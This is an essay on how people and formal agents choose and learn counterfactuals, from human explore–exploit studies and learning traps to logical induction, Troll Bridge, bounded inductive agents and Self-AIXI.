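Even accurate data from exploration can mislead an agent, because an act done at random may have different results from the same act done as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that sometimes explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's program. A random theft may not count against the agent, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing a one-off.

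Suppose an honest shift pays 100 and a theft brings in another 500. An agent that is normally honest but steals on a random 2% of shifts gets the job, and finds that shifts with a theft pay 600 and the others 100. If it concludes that it should always steal, the interviewer can see this and won't hire it, so it earns nothing. More exploration may not help, because the interviewer cares about what the agent usually does and won't hire it for occasionally choosing at random to be honest.

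People face milder versions of this problem. Someone who cancels dinner with friends once may find that they don't mind, and wrongly infer that she could cancel every time. She can avoid this mistake if she understands why they didn't mind, which she can't learn just by counting how often she has cancelled without upsetting them.

### How people explore

Ordinary choices make it hard to tell whether people seek information, because people more often choose options with higher rewards and so also know more about them. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, separated the effects of reward and information with a game called the Horizon task.

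Players choose repeatedly between two slot machines, each with payouts that vary around its own fixed average. In the version described in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, one machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is between 4 and 30 points higher or lower. Individual payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictate the first four choices in each game, and the player then makes either one or six free choices.

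As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, a player with one free choice can't benefit from anything she learns, but a player with six can. Suppose one machine always pays 50, and another always pays the same unknown amount, which is equally likely to be 40 or 58. With one choice left, the first machine is better, since the second averages 49. With six choices left, always playing the first earns 300. Trying the second and then keeping whichever machine is better earns 6 × 58 = 348 half the time and 40 + 5 × 50 = 290 otherwise, for an average of 319.

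In some games, the player sees one payout from one machine and three from the other before choosing freely. If she picks the less familiar machine more often when she has six choices left than when she has one, she is using directed exploration, which means seeking information. In other games, she sees two payouts from each, so neither machine offers more information. If having six choices left makes her pick the lower-paying machine more often, she is using random exploration, which means choosing less consistently. One can write both into a single formula:

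score of a machine = average payout so far + bonus for being less familiar + random noise

The player picks the machine with the higher score. If exploration is directed, having more free choices should increase the bonus. If it is random, having more free choices should increase the noise. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people use both kinds of exploration. The two seem to be separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of one brain region affected directed but not random exploration. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) examines why older adults explore less at random.

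Random exploration in people resembles forced exploration, except that it increases when people have more to gain from learning. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) examines whether the noise in people's choices is truly random or comes from a deterministic process. Either kind of noise should work for correcting false beliefs, provided that people can't predict it.

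Directed exploration fits the formal remedy less well, because someone who tries a new restaurant out of curiosity knows that she is exploring. But she normally takes the meal as evidence about the restaurant in general, not just about the restaurant on days when she is curious. An agent that generalised in this way could learn even from explorations it had foreseen.

### The hot stove effect

People and organisations that learn by repeating what has worked tend to reject options that at first seem worse than they are. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. The bias most obviously affects risky options, because they often start with a loss. It also affects new options, likely in part because people do many things badly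 until they have practised.

People can therefore look timid without disliking risk. Gwen cares only about her average earnings, but if many traders kept records as she does, about two-thirds would eventually leave the riverside. An observer might wrongly think that the traders in the covered market were more cautious by nature.

The bias is towards underrating options, because people keep taking the ones they overrate and so discover their mistake. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it arises whenever people choose an option less often because they think it is worse, even if they don't avoid it completely. Someone who visits one café every week and another twice a year will soon notice if she has overrated the first, but may underrate the second for years.

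Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias, but makes people more likely to persist with options that are bad. If Gwen judged the riverside once, after five days there, she would reject it 32% of the time instead of 40%. But if the riverside made money on only 40% of days, and so averaged £2 a day, five days there would earn her £15 less on average than the covered market, while one day would earn her £3 less.

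### Learning traps

Gwen's trouble begins with bad luck, but a false belief can also last when outcomes involve no luck. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, describe a version of their task in which people look at cartoon bees and decide whether to approach each one. A friendly bee gives 1 point and a dangerous one takes away 5. People learn nothing about bees they avoid.

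The bees differ in four ways, such as having spots or stripes, and only a combination of two features makes a bee dangerous. If bees with both spots and antennae sting, someone stung by one may decide to avoid all spotted bees. She never gets stung again, so her rule seems perfect, but she misses every friendly bee that has spots and no antennae. If all combinations are equally common, she earns an average of 0.5 points per bee, when she could earn 0.75 with the correct rule.

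In Rich and Gureckis's original experiment, about 45% of people settled on a rule that used only one feature, and about 20% found the correct rule. Rich and Gureckis attribute this trap to selective attention, which usually helps people learn in complicated surroundings. They tried to prevent it by giving each bee unique features, making the outcomes less predictable and hiding some features, but none of these changes helped. Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the trap lasts even when people have many opportunities to explore. People fall into it less often when they also see the outcomes of the options they avoided, which supports the view that a lack of data causes the trap.

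Staying away may be rational given what she believes. In 64 rounds, a person meets about 16 friendly bees of the kind she wrongly avoids. If she tests one, she loses 5 points if it stings and can collect about 16 points if it doesn't, so the test is worthwhile only if she thinks there is at least a 24% chance that such bees are friendly. Someone who is sure of her rule has no reason to check it, so her mistake is being that sure on so little evidence.

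### Children who learn more and earn no more

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, gave a similar task to young children. Players decided whether to put each of 16 objects on a machine. Good objects earned a sticker and bad ones cost two, and again a combination of two features made an object bad. Adults played online for stars worth a little money. In one study, 64 children and 45 adults also guessed whether each of the first four objects was good:

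| | Chance of trying an object they expected to be bad | Share of good objects tried | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 4–5 | 75.7% | 89% | 8.75 |
| Ages 6–7 | 28.5% | 77% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 6.3% | 70% | 11.16 |

Children were more likely than adults to work out the correct rule, although the researchers found no sign that their early guesses differed from adults'. The children seem to have been more willing to lose stickers to find out. Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky propose another explanation in *The benefits of immature cognitive control* (2023): children spread their attention more widely and so notice features that adults ignore.

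Liquin and Gopnik then decided which objects people saw tested, to find out whether the evidence itself made the difference. When people saw all four kinds, 59% of children aged 4 and 5 and 43% of adults gave answers that fitted the correct rule. When they saw only three kinds, as adults typically had when choosing for themselves, the figures were 16% and 6%. So adults were much more likely to learn the rule from the kind of evidence that children usually collect.

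The children didn't turn this knowledge into a higher score. One reason is that 16 rounds left them little time to use what they learned. But even after the researchers told them the rule, children tried 57% of the bad objects, compared with 7% for adults. Some of their exploration therefore seems to have been more for the enjoyment of seeing what the machine does than for learning.

### Watching other people

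People can also get evidence about an option without trying it, by watching someone else. In one of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, some people who had fallen into the trap saw the choices of a computer-controlled partner but not the results. When the partner followed the correct rule, about a third of the 25 trapped people discovered that rule, while none of the 19 who continued alone did. A partner that followed a different one-feature rule helped only a couple of people out of 24, although it also approached friendly bees that the trapped people were avoiding.

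*Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in two experiments with 324 people. Participants watched 32 of another player's choices in a row before continuing. Nearly 40% of trapped people found the correct rule after watching someone who used it, and about 30% did after watching someone with a different wrong rule. That 30% ended up with a better rule than the one they watched, so they weren't simply copying. People who already knew the correct rule almost always kept it after watching someone do worse.

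Hayes and colleagues suspect that seeing a block of the other person's choices makes that person's rule easier to recognise. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) also concludes from five experiments that recognising the rule is a major difficulty. Most trapped people in those experiments stayed trapped even after watching a partner who chose perfectly.

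Watching others try an option can correct someone's false belief about it only if she thinks their results apply to her. A diner who sees a queue outside a restaurant she dislikes can decide that the people in it have different tastes. Similarly, an agent that believes "if I take the $10, I get nothing" could repeatedly watch others collect $10 without seeing anything that contradicts its belief.

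### Choosing well the first time

Experience probably explains much of people's everyday reliability. People have spent money many times and seen others spend it, and they store averages of how well familiar acts have gone. Formal agents can learn the value of their own choices in a similar way. But people also choose well in unfamiliar situations. A traveller offered a choice of two unfamiliar banknotes, marked 50 and 100, takes the 100 without having tried either. Forced exploration can't explain this, because it sometimes makes an earlier choice worse in order to improve later ones.

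The traveller relies on her experience of other money, but she has to judge which past cases resemble this one. The person who avoids every spotted bee after one sting is also generalising from experience, but she has picked the wrong resemblance. Because she stays away from spotted bees, she never discovers her mistake.

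## Which formal models come closest to a complete account?

A formal model that fully explained how people choose would have to pass four tests:

1. It takes the $10, although it can reason about its own choice.
2. It runs with limited computing power.
3. It can take an option that nobody listed for it beforehand.
4. It copes with worlds that contain predictors or copies of it.

People pass the first two tests easily, and they pass the third whenever they think of something new to do. The fourth is hard to score because philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. At a minimum, a model should reach a definite choice without relying on a false belief about one of its options.

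An agent that follows the chicken rule passes the first test but fails the second badly. The two-stage model, in which cached values bring a few options to mind, needs little computation, but its agent has no beliefs about itself, so the first test is too easy for it. Other researchers have tried to build an agent that has limits, can think about itself and still chooses well.

### Logical induction

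An ideal reasoner has to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, but people are not. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues felt tempted to become more confident in a related, unproven conjecture, as they write in *Logical Induction* (2016). They wanted a theory of how much their confidence should change in such cases.

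Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 30 cents, although only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells one share for each digit earns an average of 20 cents per share, and the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a set of changing prices from which no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The share price for distant digits therefore has to approach 10 cents, long before anyone calculates those digits.

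Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices like these. The program also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that it wastes computing power, that most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

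A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so a theorist has to add a rule for choosing. The obvious rule is to take the bill with the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking it. Garrabrant showed in 2017 that an agent with this rule can take the $5 every day for ever. A rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. These bets push the expected payoff of the $10 down to zero, so the agent takes the $5. The bets apply only if the agent takes the $10, so they are refunded, and the trader can make them again the next day.

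Exploration ruins this trader. Suppose the agent must take the $10 whenever the market gives that act a probability below 1%. The trader's bets then sometimes count, and it loses money each time they do. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on about 99% of days.

The same agent does badly when its payoff depends on a prediction of its choice, even if the predictor has no more information than the agent. Suppose that besides the bill it receives $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it takes the $5. If it took the $5 on 99% of days, it would usually get 5 + 99 = $104. But the market sets the probability before the agent acts, so on any given day taking the $10 looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 and usually gets 10 + 1 = $11. A causal decision theorist would approve of each choice, though perhaps not of the result.

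### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a harder problem for agents that respect logic. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to it. Staying where it is is worth 0. A troll under the bridge can read the agent's program and blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. In the version for agents with probabilities, the stupid reason is the chicken rule itself:

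```
Agent:  If P(cross) = 0, cross
        If P(stay) = 0, stay
        Otherwise, take the act with the higher expected utility
        (if they are equal, stay)

Troll:  Blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of its first rule
```

The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and calculates expected utility by conditioning. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

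1. Suppose that B is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so if crossing has any probability at all, its expected utility is −10. Staying is worth 0.
3. The agent therefore can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
4. The only other reason to cross is the first rule, so the agent gave crossing a probability of 0.
5. The troll blows up the bridge in exactly this case, so B is true.
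6. The proof system can go through these steps itself, so it can prove that B is true if B is provable.
7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it stays. Yet if it had crossed because crossing looked good, the troll would have done nothing. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion were worth −0.000001, hardly worse than staying, so its refusal comes from certainty that the explosion would happen rather than from caution.

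Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so has no proof that the bridge is safe. That defence doesn't cover an agent that can weigh a small risk against a large gain. Demski compares this agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. She rejects the winning move because she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her skill instead of judging it by the position on the board.

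The chicken rule doesn't help in Troll Bridge as it does in the five-and-ten problem. There, it blocks the spurious proof about the $10. In Troll Bridge, it supplies the bad reason for crossing that makes the faulty argument work, but without it the older spurious proofs return. Exploration has the same weakness if the troll counts it as a stupid reason. Demski says, without giving the full proof, that a logical inductor that explores might cross safely many times, then discover the argument and never choose to cross again.

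Logical induction captures how people can make sensible guesses about things they haven't worked out, but it leaves out their resistance to clever arguments. For example, someone who had crossed a bridge safely a thousand times and then heard a clever argument that crossing it was dangerous would probably doubt the argument first.

### Counterfactuals as estimates of their own

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that counterfactuals might work like probabilities, with each agent having its own estimates of what its acts would lead to. Early work on probability would have stalled if people had insisted on finding the objectively right probability of everything. It was more useful to leave most probabilities to the individual and work out a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.

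The only firm rule in the most permissive version is that if an agent believes doing B would lead to A, and it does B, then A must happen. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual by acting on it. This version has no chicken rule or forced exploration. The agent tries an uncertain option only when the information seems worth the risk, and it never has to press a button it thinks would destroy the world.

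Demski thinks this version permits too much, because someone could take money from an agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones. Suppose the agent expects a box to hold $10 conditional on taking it, but its counterfactual estimate is $6. A bookmaker sells the agent a $9 contract that pays whatever is in the box, with a refund if the agent leaves the box. When the agent is about to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $7 if the agent takes the box. The agent now uses the lower estimate, so it accepts, losing $2 if it takes the box and breaking even if it leaves it. One could object that an agent that foresaw the second offer would refuse the first.

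If the two kinds of estimate have to agree, the agent seems to be back to conditioning, and so to failing at Troll Bridge. Demski answers that they should agree in real situations, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. An agent might, for example, expect 10 from crossing by both methods. In step 1 of the faulty argument, we suppose that B is provable, so in step 2 the conditional estimate drops to −10. The counterfactual estimate doesn't depend on the conditional one and can stay at 10, so the agent crosses because crossing looks good. The troll then does nothing, B is false, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Since no proof of B appears, the conditional estimate never actually drops, and the two estimates agree.

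The same approach should solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that separately estimates that taking the $10 pays $10 can keep that estimate whatever it proves about what it will do. This seems closer to human choice than the other repairs are, because people seem to know what a banknote is worth regardless of what they expect to do with it.

But learning these estimates can go wrong. Demski considers a small version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. Suppose the agent takes only the second box and finds $10. If it initially believed its choice can't affect the contents, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11, whereas if it believed the predictor is always right, it concludes that taking both would have paid $1. Nothing it sees can settle which belief is correct, so the first can last forever. Demski regards this as a failure to learn,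 but reports that Eisenstat once defended keeping the belief as reasonable for an agent that suspects the predictor rewards only experiments.

Demski would like bets on untaken acts to become void, so that they couldn't sustain a bad belief. He also requires that a proof that crossing leads to an explosion not automatically change the price of a bet about crossing. He admits that he hasn't built an agent that satisfies both demands. His proposal also leaves aside problems in which an agent should stick to a policy that it would have chosen before learning something. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses the related question of when an agent would keep its way of deciding over time. It sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones, but results about keeping a decision method don't supply the missing estimates.

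### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes no claims about what untaken options would have paid. One of its examples shows a good reason for this. An agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. No agent could know everything and always take the better option here. If it were going to take the sure payment, the other option would be worth 1 and it should switch. If it switched, the other option would be worth 0, and the sure payment would be better.

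Their agent faces a long series of choices and learns from the rewards it actually receives. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent works like this:

1. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control. None can bid more than it promises or more than it owns.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends.
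3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount in the end.

Suppose one hypothesis promises $10 for taking the $10, and another promises $11 for taking the $5. The first pays $10 and gets $10 back whenever it wins, so it never runs out of money. The second can outbid it once it has slightly more than $10, but then gets back only $5. If its allowance in round n is 1/n dollars, the round number must grow about 150-fold each time it recovers a $5 loss. The agent therefore tests the false promise infinitely many times, but the tests become extremely rare.

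A spurious counterfactual can't enter this auction, because a hypothesis makes a promise only about the option it recommends. A hypothesis on which the $10 is worthless can recommend the $5 and promise $5, but it can't lower the bid of a rival that recommends the $10.

Oesterheld and colleagues define a boundedly rational inductive agent by two conditions. First, the agent's estimates of its rewards must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run. Second, it may ignore a hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate only if it has repeatedly tested that hypothesis and the total shortfall of rewards below predictions has grown without limit. The auction is one way to build such an agent, but it is not part of the definition.

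They prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount when taken, its long-run average reward is at least that amount. They don't work through the five-and-ten problem, but the result seems to cover it. Taking the $10 always pays $10, so the agent's average reward has to approach $10, which requires taking the $10 nearly every time. In the example with the sure payment, the agent learns to take the 0.5. It also learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable.

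The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list. Suppose it can choose between a payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. An ideal agent would have to calculate the digit. An agent that can't do so should take the 0.6, because such digits seem to be 1 about half the time. This agent learns to take the 0.6 over a series of similar choices, whereas a sensible person would do so without needing the series.

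When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the present round, but cooperation isn't guaranteed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that play can settle near any pattern in which both players do better than they could guarantee on their own. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, these patterns include both players nearly always cooperating and both nearly always defecting.

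The model resembles a person with several rival hunches who trusts each according to its record, but it has no way to judge which hunches deserve a trial. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for drinking petrol, the agent has to keep drinking it. The guarantees also don't cover any particular choice, so they can't explain how someone chooses well between two new banknotes or buys one good house. The agent also receives a finished list of options in each round.

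Troll Bridge has no exact counterpart here, because the agent doesn't choose by proving things about its options. A troll that blew up the bridge during every test could keep the agent from crossing, but Demski considers such a troll merely unfair. An agent that found the bridge blown up every time it tried to cross would be right to stay away.

### Agents that predict their own acts

AIXI finds its best act by searching through everything it might do later. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that skips most of this search. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour from its past behaviour. It values each present act on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as predicted, then takes the act with the highest value:

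chosen act = arg max over acts of Q(history, act)

Q is the expected future reward, averaged over all the worlds and ways of behaving that the agent considers possible. A chess player does something similar when she judges a move by how well she usually plays the positions it leads to.

Suppose a road on the right leads to a reward of 6, while one on the left leads to a second fork, with 8 on one side and 2 on the other. AIXI goes left to get the 8. If Self-AIXI assigns itself only a 60% chance of choosing correctly at the second fork, it values the left road at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 and goes right. It would go left if its estimate of that chance were above two-thirds. Normally, Self-AIXI improves through practice, because each good choice leads it to expect better choices from itself. But if it always goes right, it gets no practice at the second fork.

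Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, assuming, roughly, that the agent's shortfall after an act it doesn't take is not much larger than its shortfall after the acts it does take. They conjecture that this assumption holds except in exotic cases. An agent that can generalise from other forks would probably satisfy it here. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that the agent still has to explore enough to get accurate data about the world.

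Offered a $5 note and a $10 note, Self-AIXI takes the $10 if it has learned what they are worth. It predicts its later acts but, like AIXI, treats the present one as an input, so expecting to take the $5 doesn't lower its estimate of what taking the $10 would yield. This relies on the same separation between agent and world that AIXI has and embedded agents lack. Self-AIXI isn't computable either, but Catt and colleagues tested a simplified version, which did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

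*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the line between agent and environment. Its agents predict their own actions and observations together, as parts of a single universe that includes them. An agent can then infer that others run similar programs and that its own action is evidence about theirs. This allows forms of cooperation that AIXI can't achieve, and the idealised agents can form consistent predictions of one another however many levels deep the predictions go. This is the strongest result here on copies. But it may cause trouble in the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that treats its present action as evidence about a copy can also treat it as evidence that its own circuits are damaged. A fix would have to block the inference about damage while still allowing the one about copies.

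People plan around their own habits, such as finishing any box of chocolates they open, and these two models capture this while the simpler ones don't. Neither model shows how people could predict their own behaviour with little computation, and both start with a fixed set of acts.

### Choosing what to think about

Resource-rational models start from the limits on thinking. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which takes the cost of thinking into account. Theorists can treat thinking itself as a series of choices. At each point, the agent can stop and take the option that now looks best, or pay for another piece of thinking:

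value of current beliefs = the larger of:
- expected utility of the best option so far
- average value of the beliefs after one more thought − cost of the thought

Suppose option A is worth 6.5, and option B is the sum of two hidden amounts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4. Each check of a hidden amount subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff. If the agent checks one amount and finds a 4, B is worth 6 on average, which is still less than A, so a single check can't change its choice. But if it also checks the other amount whenever the first is a 4, it finds that B is worth 8 a quarter of the time. This adds 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 to its payoff on average, while the checks subtract an average of 0.15. An agent that considered only the benefit of its next check would therefore stop too early.

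In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian move the problem of how long to think from the agent to its designer. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The program never has to work out how long to think, which stops the regress. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that finding such a program is generally hard, and that a designer may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference.

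This approach best explains why people think hard about choosing a house and hardly at all about lunch. An agent modelled this way easily takes the $10, but only because the modeller leaves the agent itself out of what it thinks about. If "predict what I will choose" were one of its possible thoughts, the formula would account for the effort of making the prediction but not for how the answer should affect the value of a banknote. The framework could perhaps treat "think of another option" as another thought that takes effort. The modeller would then have to specify which new options are likely to turn up, which the theory of option generation cannot yet do.

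### How the models compare

| Model | Takes the $10 | Limited computing power | Unlisted options | Predictors and copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical induction with exploration | Nearly always, in the long run | Computable, but far too slow to use | No | Fails at Troll Bridge |
| Demski's separate estimates | Yes, if it has learned them correctly | Nobody has built one | No | Meant to succeed, but unproven |
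| Bounded inductive agents | Nearly always, in the long run | Yes | No | Mostly yes |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, with its act as an outside input | No | No | No |
| Embedded predictive agents | Not shown | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing what to think about | Yes, with the agent left out | Partly | Perhaps | Not addressed |

The bounded inductive agents do best, though their guarantees concern the long run. Every model has trouble with options that nobody listed. One could combine the two-stage model with the auction, so that cached values bring a few options to mind and the hypotheses bid on those. The guarantee would then cover only those options, much as a person can choose well only among the dinners she thinks of.

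### Is there one correct theory of counterfactuals?

The models also differ in what they are meant to approximate. If there is a single correct account of what would happen if an agent acted otherwise, human intuition might be a rough version of it, and theorists could hope to find the rest. But Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for an embedded agent to choose an action that is better than the others. They write that Emmy, their example of such an agent, "is the universe poking itself". That makes it hard to say what a correct account would have to describe.

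*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case in which a counterfactual question seems to have a right answer. There is a short proof that an untaken action would pay nothing, although it seems natural to say that it would have paid 10. The post argues that we should trust this intuition, even though the case is strange enough that someone might doubt it, and conclude that the proof gives the wrong counterfactual. That conclusion makes sense only if there is something for a counterfactual to be wrong about.

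Leong objects that any account of counterfactuals is circular, because nobody can understand counterfactuals without already using them. Suppose a theorist recommends a rule for imagining other acts because agents who follow it do better. This compares how those agents do with how they would have done under another rule, which is another counterfactual.

The definition of a bounded inductive agent suggests a partial reply to Leong's circle. It compares promised rewards with those the agent actually received, so one can check whether an agent satisfies it without knowing what any untaken option would have yielded. But a designer deciding whether to build this agent or another will soon ask what rewards the other would have received. The circle therefore returns when the designer chooses the standard, though it doesn't affect the agent's learning.

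Circularity also needn't prevent reliable choice. People can't justify learning from experience without relying on experience, yet they still learn which mushrooms are poisonous. Similarly, a person can act on rough counterfactuals, see what happens, and correct them. This works for acts she sometimes performs, but several sets of counterfactuals about acts she never performs can fit everything she will ever see, as in Demski's small version of Newcomb's problem.

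Demski's comparison of counterfactuals with probability seems the most promising position. Two people can both be coherent and still disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, though observing the weather will soon correct one of them. Observation often can't correct judgements about counterfactuals, and theorists disagree mostly in the cases where it can't. Every acceptable account values the $10 at $10, but the accounts disagree about predictors and copies, which also divide philosophers. If people were approximating one correct theory, we might expect specialists to have moved closer to agreement after half a century of argument.
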